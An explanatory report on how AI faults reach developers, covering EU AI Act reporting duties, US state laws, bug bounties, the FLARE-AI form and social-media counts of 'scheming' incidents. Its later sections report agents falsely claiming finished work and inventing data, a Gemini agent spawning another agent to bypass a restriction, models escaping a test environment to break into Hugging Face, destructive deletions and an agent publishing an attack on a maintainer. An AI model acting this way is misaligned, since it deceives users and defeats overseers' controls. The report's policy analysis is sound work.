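Most of the AI Act's reporting duties concern AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than the models inside them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the definitions. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

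If the clothes shop buys a finished support tool from a software firm, the software firm is the system's provider and the shop is the deployer. If the shop builds its own agent on a rented model, it is probably both provider and deployer, because supplying a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service. In both cases, the company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose model, a separate role with its own duties.

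Four provisions matter here, with dates that take account of the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026.

| Provision | Who acts | Who receives the report or complaint | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26 | The deployer of a high-risk system | The system's provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system | A national authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026 on paper, later in practice |
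| Article 55 | The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 89 | A business that builds a system on a general-purpose model (a right, not a duty) | The AI Office | 2 August 2026 |

The developer of the model appears once as a party that must report, and never as one that receives a report.

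The European Commission's *Article 26* comes closest to what a developer would want. It requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and, where relevant, pass on what they find to the provider. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first. It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs it controls for at least six months, much longer than the 30 days that developers have typically kept theirs.

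A high-risk system is either one used for certain sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or a safety component of certain regulated products (Annex I). A refund agent fits neither category. The Omnibus has also narrowed the second category. A system used only for purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

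Article 73 then requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the report is due as soon as the provider has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and in any case within 15 days of the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A provider that rents its model from a developer may struggle to preserve the evidence, because the developer could update or withdraw the model in the meantime.

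### Whether anyone must tell the model's developer

None of these four provisions requires a deployer to inform the model's developer as such. The deployer informs the provider of the system, which can be the same company as the developer, for instance if a bank uses a credit-scoring product that the developer sells under its own name. Usually the provider is a separate software firm, and neither Article 26 nor Article 73 requires that firm to pass the report on to the developer.

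Customers can also unintentionally end their duty to report to the model's developer. If a business uses a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, the Act can treat the business as the provider of a new high-risk system, so the provider it would have to inform is itself.

The Act does require developers to give information to the businesses that use their AI. When a business becomes a system's new provider, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to tell it about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider what information, technical access and help it will give. Under the Omnibus, breaking these rules can lead to fines.

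Such an agreement could easily include a clause about reporting faults to the developer, but its purpose is to help the system's provider comply with the law. A small software firm has little power to negotiate terms with the developer of a leading model, and the developer might prefer not to receive reports that it would have to act on. The developer is likely to hear about the worst cases anyway, because a provider that has to investigate a serious incident will probably need its help.

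**Article 89** gives downstream providers, businesses that build systems on a general-purpose model, a right to complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July. A complaint must allege that the developer has broken its own obligations under the Act, for example by failing to give downstream businesses the required documentation. A false statement by the model about a refund is not in itself such a breach. The complaint must also include enough information to assess the alleged breach and explain why the business qualifies, which rules out businesses that only bought a finished tool. The business must identify itself, though the Commission promises confidentiality. Complaints go to the regulator, which would have to pass them on before the developer could fix the problem.

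### Why Article 73 applies but has little to apply to

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed only some chapters of the Act, including the one that contains Article 26. That article will apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus says that late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

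Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* therefore gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the reporting duty. But Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, tells firms that the duty will apply from the 2027 and 2028 dates. The bank's reading seems right in practice. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply yet, so providers have nothing to report under it.

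The rules cover high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So a company could put a hiring tool into service in 2026 and run it for years without any duty to report its faults under Article 26.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 already applies, unlike the rules for high-risk systems. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Their developers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

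The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with Article 55. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the article and show in some other way that it does.

Signatories to the Code commit to monitoring their models after release. Suggested methods include collecting users' feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and incident forms, paying people who find faults, watching public forums, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. To find serious incidents, developers should look at outside sources such as news reports and incident databases. They should also make it easier for downstream businesses, users and others to report incidents, for instance by telling them which channels exist. The Code can't require a downstream business,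 such as the clothes shop, to report anything.

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from the moment the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
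| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The developer should describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, and must keep its records for at least five years. Once someone recognises an incident, the developer may therefore have to keep a log for five years that it would have deleted after a month. But the root cause may depend on the deployer's prompt and tool results, which the Code gives the developer no power to demand.

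### How the EU rules have worked so far

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The best-known incidents so far did not come from business customers. In July, for example, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during one of the company's own cybersecurity evaluations and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

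OpenAI told the AI Office about that incident. It filed no formal report on another, known as RubyGems, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission wanted more details from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the number of incidents and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

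Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. One possible argument against coverage is that the Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A business customer with a strange transcript can't be expected to know whether anyone must report it when lawyers can disagree about a model that hacks another company.

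### California and New York

Two US states have passed laws about incidents involving the most capable models. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the developer of such a model to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

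The threshold for reporting is very high. An incident qualifies if a catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. An incident also qualifies if someone is killed or injured because the developer lost control of the model or an intruder got access to its weights. Finally, an incident qualifies without any injury if the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that deceives a business using it, or that business's customers, does not meet this last definition.

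SB 53 does not require deployers to report anything, but it gives them two ways to do so voluntarily. The Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public. When developers release a new model covered by the law, they must also publish a way for people to contact them, which could be just an email address.

New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, it places the duty to report on developers rather than on the businesses that use their models.

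### Whether these duties discourage looking

The European deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and the American ones when it discovers or determines that one has occurred. If a company never looks for incidents, the deadlines never start. Looking costs money, and finding an incident brings legal work, an investigation and perhaps bad publicity, so a purely self-interested company might prefer not to know about incidents.

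Defenders of the rules can reply that European law also requires companies to look for problems. Signatories of the Code commit to monitoring, deployers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them, and the providers of those systems will have to collect and review experience from their use. On this view, a company that doesn't know about a problem because it failed to look is already in breach. According to act legal, the Commission has also made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so reporting is less risky than a company might fear.

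How well this reply works depends on which company is deciding whether to look for incidents. A company that cares only about money will look if the fine for failing to monitor, multiplied by the chance that the authorities discover the failure, exceeds the cost of finding and reporting an incident. Developers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. With a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Even a 1% chance of paying that is an expected loss of €6 million, which is almost certainly more than it costs to report one incident. The clothes shop faces no such fine, because no rule in the Act requires it to monitor a refund agent.

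The reply is also weaker for developers than this calculation suggests, because the Code's monitoring concerns systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over the model. A developer can search diligently for those without ever looking for false refund messages. The Code also doesn't forbid zero data retention or sales through cloud platforms where the developer can't see the traffic, so a developer can lawfully be unable to see some of the ways its models are used.

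It is hard to avoid tying a reporting deadline to what the developer knows, since nobody can report an incident they don't know about. But lawmakers could start the deadline earlier. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed also started the 72-hour deadline when a developer learned facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. This makes it harder for developers to ignore a warning, but it doesn't help if the facts never reach them.

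### Faults that no reporting law covers

Under the AI Act, an event is a serious incident only if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that this threshold is hard to judge consistently. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems would exclude many breaches of rights by requiring reports only for large-scale and significant ones.

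Most of the misbehaviour an ordinary business sees falls far below these thresholds. The shop's twelve false refund messages a month cost it €600, but nobody has to report them under Article 26, Article 73, Article 55, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Nor does anyone have to report an agent that wrongly refuses valid refunds, claims to be looking up an order when it isn't, or tells a programmer that tests have passed when it never ran them.

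Whether a business must report misbehaviour can depend on how it uses the model. From December 2027, an employer may have to tell a hiring tool's provider if the tool falsely reports that it has read every application. If the refund agent sends one customer's address to another, other laws may require the shop to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, but the shop would still not have to tell the developer.

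Near misses are probably the biggest gap in what developers learn. Suppose an agent is told to stay out of a folder of passwords, but opens it anyway, uses one of the passwords to finish its task, and breaks nothing. The developer would want to know, because the same behaviour could be disastrous for another customer. But nobody was harmed, and if the system isn't high-risk, the business has no duty to tell anyone. The developer will find out only if someone at the business chooses to fill in a form or write to support.

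## Surveys of the channels for reporting faults

No law requires the clothes shop to report its false refund messages, so the developer will hear of them only if the shop's engineer finds a suitable channel and thinks reporting is worth the effort. Developers offer many channels, as the EU's Code of Practice encourages. But most published research covers forms meant for security researchers, and many of those forms have no place to report a fault that no attacker caused.

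### The channels open to a business

| Channel | Who mainly uses it | Would it take a report of a false refund message? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback button or command | People using the developer's own apps and coding tools | Yes, but often without a reply |
| Support ticket | Any paying customer | Yes, though it may go to a cloud company first |
| Account manager | Large customers | Yes |
| Early-access programme | Customers invited to try a model before release | Yes, while the trial lasts |
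| Public code repository | Users of the developer's published tools | Only if the fault appears in one of those tools |
| Security bounty | Security researchers | Rarely |
| Safety inbox or content form | Anyone | In principle |

The feedback button is the easiest channel to use, but it appears in the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and not in products that other businesses build on the model. If a shop that uses the model adds a thumbs-down button to its support chat, the clicks go to the shop rather than the developer. Some coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, have a command that sends the developer a complaint together with the session, which is far more useful than a click.

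Even users who have a button for reporting faults may not learn what happened to their report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe trying the feedback button in Google's product. After a thumbs-down, a user can choose the reason "Took a harmful action", which fits a misbehaving agent fairly well. But Google doesn't acknowledge the report, and the user can't find out whether anyone acted on it.

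A business can put anything it wants in a support ticket, but support staff who mostly deal with bills and outages may have no routine for passing a strange transcript to the people who train the model. On a public code repository, other users can confirm a fault and add their own cases, but a clothes shop can't post its customers' chats there. An account manager or an early-access programme gives a business a named person who knows its set-up and can reach the developer's researchers, though a small shop is unlikely to have either.

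### Bounties that expect an attacker

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities and reporting them to the company. Bounties have published rules and staff to triage the reports, but the rules are usually written for attacks on the system. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude problems with their models' output from any disclosure programmes they have. The exclusion covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

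In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts some reports that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. One category covers any potentially harmful action by an "agentic OpenAI product". Its description mentions no attacker, but the reporter has to show that the harm is plausible and material. A report of an agent deleting a user's files without being asked would probably qualify.

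The shop's false refund messages probably would not qualify, because the agent is the shop's product rather than OpenAI's and €50 a case may not count as material harm. OpenAI also considers other flaws case by case, but only if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Behaviour learned in training often has no such remedy. For attacks in which hidden text hijacks an agent, OpenAI wants the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. It sets no figure for other harmful actions, but triage staff used to that standard may give little weight to a fault that appears in 2% of refund chats.

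SpaceXAI directs complaints about its model's behaviour to a safety inbox. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed this inbox a jailbreak, with screenshots of the model giving instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. One email is weak evidence about a whole company, but a shop writing about an €80 refund would probably not get a better response.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers a much wider group of 264 AI vendors. It includes both model developers and makers of AI applications, such as a software firm that might sell the shop a finished support tool. Of these vendors, 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

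Of the policies that took a position on model extraction (copying a model by querying it), 90% accepted reports of it. The equivalent figures were 71% for prompt injection (hijacking a model with planted text), 45% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination (false information presented as fact). A false refund message would probably count as hallucination. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents and found that most incidents concerned the safety of systems' output, while vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities.

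A vendor may exclude hallucinations from its security policy because it wants them reported to customer support instead, so these figures don't prove that vendors refuse such reports. The engineer at the shop still has to work out where to send the report, and won't be paid for it.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of reporting forms while designing FLARE-AI, a form that can send one report to many organisations. They examined 12 systems, mostly as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026. Four belonged to developers (one to Anthropic, one to Google and two to OpenAI). The operators of the other eight included security coordinators, incident databases, a US government agency and an international organisation.

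Three of the four developers' forms covered only vulnerabilities. The fourth, OpenAI's form for reporting content, accepted safety incidents and was therefore the only one with an obvious place for the false refund message. It was also the only one of the four without a process for sharing reports with other affected organisations or making them public. (OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty opened too late for the comparison.)

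Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously: those run by Anthropic, the AI Incident Database and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC). Anonymity would make reporting less risky for a deployer, but only if the attached chat logs don't identify it.

The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had seven fields. The longest, from the US non-profit MITRE, had 53, of which 15 were compulsory. Long forms put reporters off, and short ones leave out information the recipient needs. Most forms, long or short, have no field for the model's version or how the reporter accessed it. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it on Anthropic's website, through their own software or inside other companies' products. If a report just says "Claude", Anthropic has to guess which model was involved and how the reporter was using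 it.

Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, because this affects how urgently they must act. Only Google's and CERT/CC's forms included this question.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about what a better reporting form should contain. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The others came from incident databases, safety organisations, bounty platforms and similar bodies. The list has no group for businesses that build products on other companies' models, although they see many of the faults.

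The developers asked for a way to identify the session in which a fault occurred, so they could find it in their logs. FLARE-AI has an optional field for this. The field should help when an ordinary customer reports promptly, but not when a customer has zero data retention, because the developer then has no log of the session.

### How FLARE-AI sorts and sends a report

The reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine the type of report. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the normal process ends and the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this.

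| | Harm has occurred | No harm yet |
|---|---|---|
| **An attacker could use it** | Security incident | Vulnerability |
| **No attacker could use it** | Real-world incident | Hazard |

The false refund message is a real-world incident because a customer did not receive her €80. A near miss, such as an agent opening a forbidden folder but causing no harm, counts as a hazard as long as no attacker could exploit the behaviour. Most developers' forms have no category equivalent to hazards.

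The reporter then sees only the questions that apply to the case. There can be up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, supporting files, and separate ratings of harm to individuals and to society. Six fields are compulsory. Longpre and colleagues added the separate ratings after academics pointed out that a fault such as excessive flattery can look minor in one chat but be serious across millions.

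FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file with a standard structure that other organisations' programs can read. If the reporter has named a model, the software preselects its developer, along with the coordinators and databases that handle that type of report. The reporter decides which of them should receive the file. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy, and a reporter who distrusts the routing can download the file and send it by other means. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

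A form cannot determine what caused a fault. FLARE-AI has an optional part for stating what was responsible for the flaw, but some of the academics doubted that a reporter could know whether the training data or the system prompt was to blame. The shop's engineer could at least attach her system prompt and the refund tool's output, which would help the developer more than her guess about the cause.

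### What the user sessions tested, and who has adopted the form

In the user sessions, security researchers and professional testers used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had already found. Some terms confused them, some questions needed an "unknown" option, and they could upload files but not explain what was in them. Longpre and colleagues fixed these problems.

The sessions therefore tested whether experts could complete the form, not whether people would report more flaws, developers would triage reports faster or organisations would coordinate better. Longpre and colleagues leave those three questions to future research. The testers also already understood the flaw they were reporting, whereas the engineer at the shop has twelve strange chats and only suspects a fault. Nobody has shown that she would find the form easy or choose to use it.

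It is unclear whether any developer has adopted FLARE-AI. When it launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues described it as a demo that sent reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* identifies CERT/CC as one of them, connected through the platform it uses to handle vulnerabilities. Experts there will review incoming reports and, where they think it warranted, arrange disclosure to the affected developers and vendors. CERT/CC usually works on security, so a report of a false refund message may not pass this review.

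Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the system's design, but that is a much smaller commitment than dealing with the reports submitted through it. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Carnegie Mellon University names a developer that has agreed to take those reports. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called the project early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to engage.

### Faults that several models share

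The idea behind FLARE-AI comes from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a 34-author paper that Longpre and Appel summarise. The paper starts from the observation that a flaw in one developer's model is often present in other developers' models. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Appel explains that this can happen when models have similar architectures or learn from similar data. According to Longpre, people at the time either quietly emailed one developer about a flaw and never heard of it again, or posted it on social media.

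All the models that Sadon and colleagues tested, from several developers, falsely claimed at least once to have completed an action, so the fault seems to be shared. Its causes may differ between models, so one developer's fix might not work on another's model. But a developer can benefit from a competitor's report without knowing the cause, by running the same test on its own model.

The 2025 paper proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass such reports on. A reporter would send it one standard report, and the centre would work out who was affected and inform them. For sensitive flaws, it would also set a period for repairs before public disclosure. It would inform app makers as well as model developers, so a firm selling support tools could learn of a fault involving false refunds before its own customers ran into it.

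The paper also calls on developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and these terms, read broadly, could cover ordinary safety research. Researchers also fear losing their accounts. A deployer needs this protection less because it comes across faults in normal use. It might still need protection if an engineer replayed a failing chat thousands of times to measure how often the fault occurs, since this could look like abuse.

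Confidentiality agreements can also stop a report from reaching everyone affected. OpenAI and Anthropic both require them for their bounties on jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that someone who has signed one may not be free to warn a second developer about the same jailbreak. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with hacking is open to anyone, requires no confidentiality agreement and explicitly lets people inform other affected companies, but it pays nothing.

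Two other efforts to pool reports are under way. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) describes a bill, introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database of them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that businesses that use AI had proposed an exchange, to be run by an alliance of more than 120 organisations, including Visa, BlackRock and Adobe. The alliance would analyse the incidents it received, notify those affected and look for recurring failures. Of these schemes, this one comes closest to what a deployer needs, because it could combine the individual cases that each firm sees. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance.

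### What developers disclose about feedback

Two reviews have examined how openly developers deal with reports and feedback. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek. According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), it assessed 19 activities using more than 150 documents. The report concludes that developers prioritise feedback on security risks over feedback on broader safety concerns. Some developers volunteer information about security incidents, but wider harms to users and society are often overlooked. This matches the pattern in the bounty rules and suggests that faults involving no attacker are neglected outside bounty programmes too.

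The review rates developers' progress on sharing user feedback as moderate, both for the leading companies and for the rest. Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* explains that sharing here means publishing how users submit feedback, what they send and how the developer uses it. The rating describes change over a year. It doesn't measure how much any developer now publishes or how well a developer acts on the feedback.

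*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored a slightly different set of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven of these concern monitoring after release, for example whether a company discloses a bug bounty that covers the model, a process for reporting flaws, a policy on legal action against good-faith researchers, or a way to submit feedback together with a summary of the feedback received.

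| Company | Score on the seven indicators |
|---|---|
| IBM | 100% |
| Writer | 86% |
| OpenAI, AI21 Labs | 71% |
| Anthropic, Amazon | 57% |
| Google, Mistral | 43% |
| Meta | 29% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI | 0% |

The average score was 43%. Two of the seven indicators concern incidents, one for security and one for misuse. None covers whether a developer discloses incidents in which the model went wrong without anyone attacking or misusing it, so a company could get full marks without disclosing an incident such as a false refund message.

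The scores also measure disclosure rather than performance. Anthropic has a bug bounty but didn't get the point for it because it hadn't published key terms of the programme. A developer that answered every customer's complaint within a day but never wrote about it would score badly. A high score evidently doesn't guarantee that a developer hears from its customers about how they use its models, since IBM and Writer came top, yet both disclose that they lack information from deployers about how much their models are used and what for.

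### Private channels that nobody has surveyed

All these studies rely on public forms and policies, or on the opinions of experts who mostly research flaws or receive reports of them. A large customer, such as a bank that spends millions a year on a model, can also raise a fault with its account manager, or object before release if it has early access to the next version. No published survey covers how many reports arrive in these ways, how many concern misalignment or what developers do with them.

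The surveys may therefore understate how much developers hear from their customers. They also can't show whether private channels work well. If those channels do, developers probably learn most about faults in their largest customers' products and little about faults at small businesses, such as a clothes shop that uses a model to handle returns. Large customers also have more engineers to write careful prompts and checks, so the faults they report may differ from those small businesses see.

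### Whether reports should be private or shared

The best-known argument for private channels is security, because criminals can use a jailbreak if a researcher publishes it before the developer has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want much more openness, but they accept that confidentiality agreements address a serious risk. Google prefers the reporting buttons in its products to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, because it says fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

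Private channels have practical advantages too. The developer can ask the customer questions, look at the logs with permission and test a repair with the business that found the fault. The customer doesn't have to show its chats to anyone else. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence PBC, warned in Knight's article that a shared system could attract a very large number of reports, many of them trivial. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a tempting target for attackers.

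The argument for shared channels is that a private report lets one company decide how serious the fault is, when to repair it and whether to tell anyone, and that company has reasons to play the fault down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from keeping records of their models' risks. Other developers whose models have the same fault don't hear about it, and nobody outside the company can count how often it occurs. Developers have a private arrangement for sharing information about jailbreaks through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but how much they use it is not public.

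The security argument for secrecy is fairly weak for faults that involve no attacker. A criminal gains little from knowing that support agents sometimes announce refunds that never happened. The privacy argument is much stronger, because the evidence consists of customers' conversations. Splitting the report is probably sensible, so that the developer gets the full log in private and a shared body gets a short description without personal data. FLARE-AI's design allows for this, with full technical details going to developers and only public information to incident databases.

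Splitting the report doesn't give the shop a better reason to write it. A report on the rare fault in the earlier calculation was worth only €6 to each deployer. If the engineer's time costs €75 an hour, she has to finish the form in less than five minutes for the report to be worth the cost.

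## Counts of incidents that businesses and users make public

An engineer who has no time for a reporting form may still post a screenshot on social media, which takes a minute and sometimes gets a faster answer than a support ticket. Researchers have begun to collect and count such posts. The counts are good evidence that AI models deceive people and ignore instructions in ordinary use as well as in laboratory tests. But they don't reliably show how often this happens, and they miss most of what a business such as the clothes shop sees.

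### How researchers found 698 incidents on X

The largest count comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which means a model must do something its user, deployer or developer did not intend and conceal it. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may have only one of these features. For example, an agent that openly ignores an order to stop would qualify, even if it did no harm.

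The researchers collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts and was instructed to keep any doubtful ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the text and images of the remaining posts and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event.

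| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that the first model kept | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

To score 5, a post needs a transcript or screenshot in which misalignment or concealment is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. The evidence can be partial, the behaviour minor or the source a little doubtful. Almost three-quarters of the 698 incidents (516) scored 5, the minimum to qualify. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

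The researchers instructed Claude to choose the lower score when unsure and to mark down ordinary errors, jailbreaks, jokes, complaints about political bias and long role-plays about AI consciousness. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. That is respectable, but the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include an example of each behaviour they were looking for. The check therefore can't show how many of the 895 posts a human expert would have rejected. Many of the incidents also involve Claude models, so Claude is not an ideal choice to score them.

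Merging posts about the same event made a large difference in some cases. For example, 112 of the 895 posts were about an agent that deleted many of one user's emails while running on OpenClaw, a free harness that anyone can download.

### What the incidents look like

In the most common deceptions, the model pretended to have done work, as happened with the refund. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 told a programmer it had saved files to disk. The programmer asked it twice to check, and it confirmed the files were there. It had kept them only in its working memory, and they disappeared when the software compressed that memory. Another agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard, then invented data to make the repair look successful. It said it did this "so you'd stop being angry".

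Other agents got round restrictions. One running on Gemini was allowed to plan software changes but not to make them, and reportedly started a second agent that had permission to make them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no cases of models deliberately failing tests or faking good behaviour during training, which they attribute to these behaviours being specific to testing and training.

In the most harmful cases, it was often unclear whether the AI was scheming. Claude Code ran a command that destroyed a system holding two and a half years of students' work. Google's coding tool Antigravity, asked to clear a cache, erased a user's entire drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that misunderstood instructions could explain losses like these.

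An outside victim reported the incident that scored 8. An OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a maintainer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and prejudice. Shambaugh described the incident on his own blog, and the agent's owner later published its system prompt, which did not explicitly call for such an attack. Outsiders could therefore rule out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the owner had ordered it. Few public cases include both the victim's account and the system prompt.

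### Why the count rose

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. To test whether people were simply posting more, they compared this increase with the growth in posts that passed the first filter, which was 1.7-fold, and in posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction, which was 1.3-fold. The share of filtered posts with credible evidence roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

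The increase is too large to be chance, and growth in posting explains only part of it. But neither comparison measures how much people used the models. OpenClaw and several models designed to work as agents came out during the same five months, and an agent with access to someone's files can do much more that is worth posting about than a chatbot can. A fivefold rise in agent runs would account for about the whole increase with no change in the fault rate per run, and a tenfold rise would mean that the fault rate had halved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list more capable models, wider use, changed reporting habits and changed behaviour as possible causes, and they don't claim to know which mattered most.

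CLTR now runs the search continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory. The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on CLTR's August figures. In one of the more elaborate July cases, an agent imitated its user's writing style to fake an instruction to delete a source code directory. Most of the incidents had not caused serious harm.

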